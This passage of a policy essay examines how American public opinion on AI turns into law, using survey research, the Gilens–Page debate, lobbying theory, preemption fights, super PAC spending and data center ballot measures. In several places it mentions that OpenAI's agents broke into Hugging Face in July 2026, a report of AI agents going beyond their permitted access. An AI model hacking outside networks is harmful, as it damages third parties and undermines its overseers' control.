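Reason argues that the issue mattered more than vote choices show. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and Reason suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the candidates differed little on them. If so, candidates had already yielded to public opinion before anyone voted. This explanation is plausible for data centers, which voters restricted in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. It is harder to apply to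 the testing of frontier models, because few voters seem to have been thinking about it.

### Do people know enough to guide policy?

Most people know little about AI, so a critic could say that governments should not rely on their answers to polls about it. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people to pick out an AI application from a list that included an electric pencil sharpener, an AI company from a list that included the shipping company Maersk, and a feared consequence of AI from a list that included the reversal of Earth's magnetic poles. Only 23% got all three of these easy questions right. Yet 70% of Americans describe themselves as somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, according to Gallup.

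An older version of the objection holds that many survey answers are not real opinions. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people without a view answer more or less at random, and so give a different answer when asked again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.64 on the expected effect of AI on the country and 0.55 on data centers nearby. Random answers would give a correlation near zero, so most people were not guessing, although quite a few changed their minds. The center did not publish a correlation for its question on regulation.

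In the conjoint experiment, people who answered all three knowledge questions correctly preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, though they favoured government over firms more strongly. This makes it hard to dismiss the preference for safety as a product of ignorance. It doesn't prove that teaching people about AI would leave their priorities unchanged, since knowledgeable people differ from others in many ways.

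Defenders of public opinion reply that voters, like legislators, can set the aims of policy and leave the means to experts. The surveys suggest that people already separate aims from means in roughly this way. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough about AI. When asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33% were unsure. Similarly, participants in the conjoint experiment had a clear preference about the purpose of the rules but a weak one about who should develop them.

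What the public wants depends partly on what it believes about the facts. People who think AI is dangerous put more weight on safety, so a public that misjudges the danger may ask for too much caution or too little. Experts can correct such mistakes only if the public believes them, and it may not, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for AI firms.

Experts also make choices about aims when they choose the means. An engineer who decides that a model may be released if the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in 10,000 has decided how much risk other people must bear. Longer testing might also postpone something people want, since 57% of Americans expect AI to help medical research. Experts can estimate how many months a treatment would be delayed and how much risk the delay would remove, but whether the tradeoff is worthwhile is a value judgment. A future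 conjoint experiment could measure how much delay people would accept by using numbers of this kind instead of the words "safety" and "innovation".

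## How public opinion becomes law

Most Americans tell pollsters that the government has done too little about AI, but no one has to act on a poll. Before public opinion can change what an AI firm does, something usually has to make the issue matter more to voters, politicians have to think that acting on it will win votes, Congress has to pass a bill, and an agency has to carry out the law.

American drug regulation went through all of these steps in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten the rules on drug makers was in trouble in Congress when newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, had caused thousands of severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. The scandal gave Congress a reason to pass the existing bill, which it did unanimously within months. The bill's best-known provision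 required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they sold it, even though thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was its safety.

### Where a popular demand can stall

Thalidomide was a focusing event, a sudden and visible scandal that draws public attention to an issue. AI may do harm that is much harder to see. If a chatbot steers some borrowers away from cheaper loans, there is no single event for the public to notice. Even a dramatic incident may not concern most voters much. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI executives began asking for limits, but even then very few Americans named technology as the country's top problem.

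Politicians then have to expect that the issue will move votes. Suppose 200,000 voters in a district want compulsory testing of frontier models, but only 1% of them would change their vote over it. Another 20,000 oppose the tests because their jobs depend on technology companies, and 20% of them would change their vote. A representative who backs the tests gains 2,000 votes and loses 4,000, even though supporters outnumber opponents ten to one. If an accident made 3% of the supporters willing to change their vote, backing the tests would gain 6,000 votes and become the safer choice. The representative would gain none of those votes, however, if the rival candidate also backed the tests.

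A bill must also get past its veto points, the stages where one actor can stop it. In Congress these normally include a committee in each chamber, a vote in the House, a Senate vote that often takes 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. If a bill had an 80% chance of passing each of these five stages, and the stages were independent, it would become law about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

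Things can still change when lawmakers are deadlocked. Daniel Shaviro, a professor of tax law at New York University, made this point in a seminar that UVA Law (2022) recorded. If nobody adjusts tax brackets for inflation, people's real tax bills change without any vote in Congress. A system that makes laws hard to pass therefore favours changes that happen without legislation. AI is an extreme case, because a firm can release a stronger model without an act of Congress, and the technology keeps changing while a bill to govern it waits in committee.

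After a bill passes, an agency has to write specific rules that firms can follow. A law might require "adequate testing" and leave officials to decide whether that means two weeks or six months. Congress can underfund the agency, and AI firms can outbid it for engineers and challenge its rules in court. The 1962 drug law also applied to medicines already on sale, and the Food and Drug Administration was still reviewing them in the 1970s.

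### The public as a thermostat

Passing a law also changes public opinion. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In his model,

demand for more policy = preferred level − present level.

A hypothetical scale for AI rules runs from 0, no rules, to 100, a ban on frontier models. If the public prefers 60 and the present level is 20, demand for more regulation is 40. If Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 45, demand falls to 15, although nobody has changed their mind about how strict the rules should be. If a disaster later moves the preferred level to 80, demand rises to 35. If Congress overreacts and raises the level to 90, demand becomes −10 and the public wants looser rules.

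Polls that ask whether the government has done too little about AI measure the gap between current policy and what people want, rather than how much regulation they want. Under the thermostat model, the share answering "too little" should drop after Congress passes a serious AI law. Opponents of the law could present the drop as a change of heart, but they would be wrong if people wanted as much regulation as before and the drop only reflected the new law.

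Wlezien tested the idea on federal spending in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), and found that Americans' support for more spending on defence and social programmes fell after Congress had appropriated more. Voters can follow spending fairly easily because the news can report that a budget went up or down, but few could say how strict a set of testing rules is. Suppose the public wants a strictness level of 60, and a law raises the true level from 20 to 30. If the law's title and signing ceremony persuade people that the level is now 55, demand for stricter rules will fall to 5 instead of 30. AI firms that want to avoid strict rules therefore have a reason to welcome mild ones, or a well-publicised voluntary accord.

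### 1,779 proposals

The thermostat model describes what the public asks for more than whether the public gets it. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to find out whether it does. The study used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Researchers then searched news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years.

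For each question, Gilens and Page estimated the support of people at the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and of people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the position of powerful interest groups, using *Fortune* magazine's lists of the strongest lobbies and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Their index of group support was

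ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1),

where *F* is the number of groups in favour, *O* is the number opposed, and a group with only a mild position counts as half. The logarithms make a second group on one side matter more than an eleventh.

They first related policy change to each of these measures separately, then put all three into one model, so that each coefficient shows one measure's influence with the other two held constant. All the measures run from 0 to 1.

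| Whose preferences | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens have almost no influence in the joint model, which also accounts for the affluent and interest groups, though they seem to have plenty when considered alone. When the affluent and interest groups were neutral, a proposed change had about a 30% predicted chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. The predicted chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups moved from strong opposition to strong support.

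Gilens and Page also found that changes supported by 80% of the public were adopted only about 43% of the time, and changes supported by a narrow majority about 30% of the time. Even when the affluent and interest groups both strongly favoured a change, it had only a 56% chance of being adopted. Gilens and Page blame the many veto points in the American system, which make it easier for a majority to block a change than to pass one.

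### The dispute over the near-zero estimate

Journalists reported the study as proof that America was an oligarchy, and other political scientists began to criticize it. Their main objection is that average and affluent people want nearly the same things. The correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error, so it is hard to tell which group politicians are listening to.

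Bashir (2015) simulated data in which average citizens had real influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, and reported that Gilens and Page's method still estimated their influence as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens reran the simulation and found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, which had unusually weak links between average citizens and policy. Without that filter, and without a step that had shrunk the coefficients, fewer than 1% of trials gave a result near zero. Bashir's objection to the study therefore fails, but other objections do not depend on the simulation.

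*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, takes the simpler approach of counting how often each group won, using the same 1,779 proposals. Majorities of the rich and the middle were on the same side in 89.6% of them. The rich won 98 (53%) of the 185 disagreements and the middle won 87 (47%). A gap this small could easily be due to chance, and it is hard to reconcile with Gilens and Page's statement that citizens who disagree with the elite "generally lose".

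But winning 47% of the time does not show that the middle had influence. Only 60 of the 185 disputed proposals passed, and the middle was more often on the side that wanted no change. If every disputed proposal had had the same chance of passing, whoever supported it, the middle would have won about 53% of the time. In 67 of its 87 wins, the proposal failed. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for those that only the middle favoured. That gap may also be due to chance, but it is the relevant one for people who want a new law.

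Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, distinguished getting the policies you want from influencing them. A passenger who happens to be going the driver's way will arrive, but has no control over the car. He was answering Peter Enns, who had argued that policy usually matches middle-income Americans' preferences and that this is why they do not revolt. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that representation by coincidence could be worrying, but disagreed about how common it was and what it implied.

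Enns (2026) goes further in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, arguing that Gilens's earlier choice to look only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points creates Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within each part of the data vanishes in the combined data.

A hypothetical example shows how combining two groups of proposals can hide the link between support from the poor and the chance of passing. Among proposals that the rich like more than the poor do, those with 30% support from the poor pass 40% of the time, and those with 50% support pass 50% of the time. Among proposals that the poor like more, those with 50% support from the poor pass 30% of the time, and those with 70% support pass 40% of the time. Within each group, more support from the poor goes with a better chance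 of passing. But if equal numbers from each group are combined, the chance is 40% at every level of support, as if the opinions of the poor made no difference.

The real data showed a similar pattern. When Enns accounted for which group liked a proposal more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the coefficient for the rich fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He does not conclude that the two groups have equal influence. When he simulated a government that listened only to the rich, the corrected estimates still showed the poor having influence. He also argues that the 2014 model, which used all the proposals, depends too heavily on a guess about how much survey error the income groups share.

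So nobody has a reliable estimate of the average citizen's influence, and the claim that it is close to zero should be dropped. Unequal influence is still plausible. In an exchange with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) found it hard to believe that influence does not rise steeply between the 90th percentile of income and the top. Enns agreed, but the data cannot test this because none of these studies measured the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which he compares to the income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California.

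The finding about large majorities has held up better. Bashir calculated that policy changes happened 47% of the time when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted them, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of the affluent did. Public support for AI rules therefore doesn't guarantee a law, even when the affluent share it.

Interest groups still had influence in the critics' analyses. When Enns treated the public as a whole, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For AI, the influence of interest groups probably matters more than the dispute about income. Well-off people care somewhat less about AI safety than others do, but the organised opposition to strict rules comes mostly from companies and investors.

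### Why companies organise and the public doesn't

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can have more political influence than millions of people. Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI firms $1 billion a year each and would be worth $40 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $10 billion a year and the firms would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each firm would readily spend $50 million on lobbyists to stop it. Hardly anyone would spend an evening a week campaigning for $40, especially since they would get the $40 anyway if others campaigned.

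The political scientist David Truman had been more optimistic, expecting politicians to look after unorganised people for fear that they might organise later. Gilens and Page found no sign of this, though the doubts about their estimate for average citizens apply here too. Their figures on lobbying fit Olson's theory better. Together, business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups (coefficients of 0.43 and 0.24), mainly because about twice as many business groups were active on each issue. A single business group had no more influence than a single mass-membership group.

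Olson's argument also helps explain why data centers have provoked more effective opposition than frontier models have. A data center threatens one town with noise and higher electricity bills, and the residents know each other and can fill a council meeting. An AI-assisted pandemic could harm anyone, and nobody knows in advance that they will be a victim. Wealthy donors can get around this problem by funding a campaign group themselves, but the group then depends on what the donors want.

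George Stigler, another economist, applied similar reasoning to agencies in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, above all to keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, can happen without bribery because officials often meet the industry's experts and rarely hear from anyone else. Officials may also rely on the industry to do part of their job, as aviation regulators did when they let Boeing's employees certify parts of its aircraft.

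Businesses can capture policy more easily when voters aren't following the issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters never think about these rules, and organised managers generally got the ones they wanted. Politicians could not win votes by learning the subject, so they left much of the detail to working groups full of business people, and journalists relied on the same people to explain it. Managers had much less control over the rules on executive pay, which made voters angry, because expertise helps lobbyists less when politicians could lose their seats over an issue.

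Culpepper's cases come from company law in a few rich countries, and public attention alone does not defeat business. The proposals that Gilens and Page studied were prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, yet most still failed. Culpepper's argument is most useful for predicting when AI firms will get their way. A bill may pass in the weeks after an accident, when the public is paying attention and few politicians want to vote against safety. A year later, officials decide which models count as frontier models and what a test must include, and by then the firms' engineers and lawyers may be the only outsiders still involved. The thermostat effect adds to the firms' advantage, because the law itself has reduced the public's demand for action.

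### Asking the public for comments

Governments can hear from outsiders at this stage by inviting comments. In the United States, a 1946 law generally requires agencies to do so before they finalize a binding rule. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined who took part in three consultations on AI and what the governments did with the answers.

The American consultation, in early 2024, concerned models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It drew 326 comments, about one for every million Americans. Officials announced it in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal. They asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Individuals sent 74% of the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think most people who replied already had a stake in the argument over open models. The agency's final report said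 that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions.

Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its plan for ethical AI, and did not attach the draft to the announcement. Seventy-three people replied, more than half of them academics. The government published the final version six days after the deadline and said that citizens' comments had improved it. Aaronson and Moreno found that it had the same structure and content as the draft, and that no changes were marked as coming from the public. When they asked the ministry, it replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones.

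Australia tried harder to involve the public. Its 2023 consultation lasted two months and included a virtual town hall with 345 participants and a series of smaller meetings. It received 510 written submissions from a population less than a tenth the size of America's. The government published an account of what it heard and linked some of its plans, including a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards, to particular submissions. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that all three governments consulted the public without responding to it, which seems harsh on Australia.

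A consultation can be useful even if it draws few comments, because one engineer who spots a flaw in a draft may help more than 10,000 people who write that AI frightens them. But officials who want to know what the public will accept learn little from a few hundred volunteers, and would learn more from a survey of a random sample. Firms can also pay staff to answer all 52 sub-questions in the American consultation, while most individuals who replied answered only a few.

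Aaronson and Moreno suggest that Australia may have had more replies partly because the Robodebt scandal made people more willing to take part. While Australia's consultation was open, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used an automated system to demand money unlawfully from people on welfare.

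## The political contest over AI in the United States, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, American voters who wanted limits on AI faced the industry's money and the many stages at which a bill can stall. The first big fight was over a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

### The ban on state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. This was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The bill contained no federal AI rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

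A budget bill suited the ban's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but Senate rules keep out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, worked around this rule by making the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband grants (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). States would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws.

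Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states objected to the ban. Groups as far apart as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

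The ban the Senate removed had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But the count exaggerates the opposition, because supporters of a measure have little reason to cast an unpopular vote for it once it is sure to lose. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban, so even Cruz must have voted to remove it.

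Ordinary voters may not have had much influence on the result either. The ban's most prominent opponents were state officials defending their own powers. They were already organised, which is a large advantage under Olson's theory, and they had the easier task because they only had to block a change.

### The executive order and the states

Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill later in 2025, but Congress left it out after resistance from both parties, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and deny some broadband money to the states that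 had them. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline and car emissions rules, where Congress restricted what states could do. The Justice Department's task force has no such statute to enforce, so it must persuade judges that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was among those who said that an executive order "can't block states", as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

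The order may still have had an effect in Colorado, where a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), Musk's company xAI sued in April to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The timing suggests that Colorado feared losing in court. But other states had also been retreating from broad AI bills, because governors thought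 the bills were too hard on the industry.

Legislators elsewhere mostly kept working on AI bills. At least 38 states already had AI laws when the task force began work in January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Illinois lawmakers passed safety rules for advanced models almost unanimously. As of June, the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state.

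The industry also lost in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the CCIA's count, states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 out of 1,134 bills. A company that wants to stop such laws individually has to fight in dozens of state capitals, which helps explain why the industry wanted Congress to stop them all.

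Companies can also sue, though their lawsuits have decided little so far. In July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the ban passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed.

### Eleven bills and no vote

Congress was already preparing a bill when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school lessons, worker training and safety rules for the largest models.

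Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been a single bill. Any of them could have held it up, so its drafters split it. Eleven bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

The safety rules for frontier models, the part that mattered most to AI firms, were not among the eleven. Obernolte and Trahan had put them in the separate Frontier Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and was still waiting for a hearing. Splitting the draft had helped its less disputed parts but not the safety rules.

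Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the pieces for a floor vote in December. On 16 September, four days after the AI executives asked for limits, 107 House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. As members of the minority, they could not schedule the vote themselves.

The break-ins prompted new proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed. But AP reported that, as late as 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should include. Unlike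 the thalidomide scandal, the Hugging Face break-in left no injured victims for newspapers to photograph, and the president did not want new limits.

Congress moved faster on data centers. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, and others had introduced only in September. It would protect electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centers and make changes to federal permitting that developers may welcome. A bill that offers something to both customers and developers can get well past 60 votes, but a compulsory safety test offers AI firms much less.

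### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI policy in the 2026 elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stricter safeguards.

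NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won (85%), with two races still undecided at the time. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won (59%). From these figures alone, Leading the Future looks more effective.

A group can get a high win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. Suppose it gives money to 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and to eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money makes no difference, it should expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners out of 48, one more than Leading the Future had. A better measure is

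extra wins = actual wins − wins expected without the money.

Suppose a second group backs 17 candidates who each have a 40% chance of winning. It should expect about seven to win, so if ten do, its spending may have changed some results, even though its win rate is much lower than the first group's. Estimating how many wins the spending added would require a forecast for each race that excluded the spending's effect.

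Leading the Future favoured safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records and independent race ratings to show that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections by late October. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED figures that Stan cites.

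Leading the Future's network lost its riskier bets. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Stan, or more than $4.1 million, according to NDTV Profit. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. These defeats don't prove that the money was useless or harmful. Leading the Future's allies spent heavily on Graham's campaign in its final weeks, when the seat looked in danger. Spending on struggling candidates makes money look less effective than it is, just as spending on safe seats makes it look more effective.

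The amount spent on each race matters too. On election night, *Election results*, a page on the writer Molly White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, covered earlier primary spending by AI and crypto groups in 88 seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those seats, but 28% of their money had gone to the losing side, so they had evidently spent much more per seat where they lost.

White's tracker puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, while the figures in NDTV Profit add up to at least $117 million. Part of the gap comes from what each count includes. The tracker's total excludes, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

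Money given to a safe candidate can still buy influence, because the winner may take a donor's calls and a group may need only a few allies in Congress to hold up a bill. Some of the winners Leading the Future supported sound sympathetic. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom it backed with nearly $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". But Byron Donalds, who won in Florida with its support, came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

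According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Voters who see an advert paid for this way may not know, and cannot always find out, that an AI firm's investors funded it.

### The Bores race

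The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

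The side that wanted more regulation lost despite spending nearly twice as much, though many people took the result as a victory for the industry's money. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the issue could still choose Lasher. The industry removed one particularly experienced opponent but probably gained little in Congress from the seat.

Leading the Future may have cared more about deterring other politicians than about defeating Bores. In 2024, the crypto industry had shown how a group could raise a huge fund and use it to punish candidates who favoured regulation. A legislator who saw the group spend $8 million attacking Bores might decide not to pursue AI regulation. Counting wins and losses would miss this effect, which could occur even if the attacks changed no votes in Manhattan.

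In this case the threat also provoked resistance. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants more regulation, launched the same month to counter groups like Leading the Future. Leading the Future lost Brockman's second donation because of the protest by OpenAI's staff. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom the network had named, distanced himself from it in October, and Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As a losing candidate, he had good reason to say so, but the donors' retreat suggests that at least some of them agreed.

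### Towns against data centers

On 3 November, voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centers, according to NDTV Profit. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counted 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which went in favour of limits. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* puts the figure at 43 of 44. The election site Ballotpedia, which included measures from earlier in 2026, puts it at 46 of 47, according to Chen (2026) in *Election results 2026*. The totals differ because the sources counted different measures, but in all of them nearly every measure went in favour of limits. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large industrial projects.

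According to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), 77% of voters opposed the data center developments, and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the ballot measures. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, told Capital B that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The real ratio may have been much lower, but the spending did not save the projects.

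A town can act quickly because its voters can make the rule themselves. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents who wanted to stop large data centers first filed their petition on 3 August but were 20 valid signatures short. With hours left, they went out to collect more and qualified with 229, 17 more than they needed. Three months later, more than 76% of voters backed the limit. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the Frontier Act 11 days before the residents first filed, and Trahan was still rewriting it in late November.

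Local land-use rules also constrain companies directly, because a company cannot build without permission to use the site. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, banned data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, blocking a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028. The ban did not require a federal agency to write detailed rules or hire engineers. Sometimes public opposition works without a vote. In Upper Sandusky, the developer of a $900 million project withdrew its zoning request after residents packed public meetings.

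Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects between March and June 2025, up from $64 billion over roughly the previous ten months. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that construction was booming at the time, so part of the increase may simply reflect there being more projects. The total also includes projects that were delayed but not canceled, such as a $17 billion development near Atlanta that was on hold because of a 180-day county moratorium.

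Many of the new limits on data centers are narrow or temporary. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and companies can move other projects to towns that allow them. According to National Law Review, owners of existing data centers may be able to charge higher rents because the limits make competing sites harder to build. A town's ban can slow an AI firm's growth by making computing power scarcer, but it doesn't require the firm to test its models or keep its agents out of other people's networks.

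### AI and the Democratic victory

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans. Some of the winners had made AI central to their campaigns. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers", according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

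But Democrats also won in places where AI was not the main issue, because the country was turning against the governing party. In the exit poll, AI and data centers ranked well behind the cost of living and the war in Iran. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* attributes Democratic victories in Texas and South Carolina to national conditions that strongly favored the party. Republicans lost nearly every statewide race in Texas even though Musk spent roughly $224 million there. Graham might have lost South Carolina even if the state had no data centers.

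Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, helps separate the effect of party from that of a candidate's position on AI. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, including those whom Public First backed because they favoured safeguards. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for their position on AI, those who favoured safeguards should have done better than the other Republicans, so party seems to have mattered more. Reason's finding that Democrats who advertised on data centers had weaker results may also support this.

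A proper test would compare how far similar districts swung. If Democrats gained eight points where a data center was a big local issue and seven points elsewhere, the local issue would explain about one point of their gain. This comparison would miss the effect of any dislike of AI that was equally strong everywhere, because that dislike would raise the Democratic vote in both groups.

The ballot measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centers than the House and Senate results, because voters could reject a project without rejecting a party. A majority of Republicans also oppose new data centers in their own communities, according to Capital B. The House and Senate results support the weaker claim that politicians now believe closeness to the AI industry is politically dangerous. That belief can change how they vote in Congress even if AI affected the election less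 than they think.

### The new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will decide which AI bills reach the floor of each chamber, which removes the obstacle that held up the eleven bills. Passing a law will still be difficult. Even if every Democrat supports a bill, it will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and, if every House member votes, 31 House Republicans. Two days after the election, Leading the Future's spokesman cited the 60-vote requirement in arguing that supporters of regulation needed a broad coalition.

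Congress can do some things by majority vote. Jones Walker expects committees to use hearings and subpoenas early, and notes that lawmakers could refuse to fund lawsuits against state AI laws. The president must also sign spending bills, but he needs them to keep the government open, which gives Congress bargaining power. The Senate can also reject his nominees to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

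Democrats have not yet agreed on who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. The same divisions had led Obernolte and Trahan to split up their draft.

### One national rule or fifty

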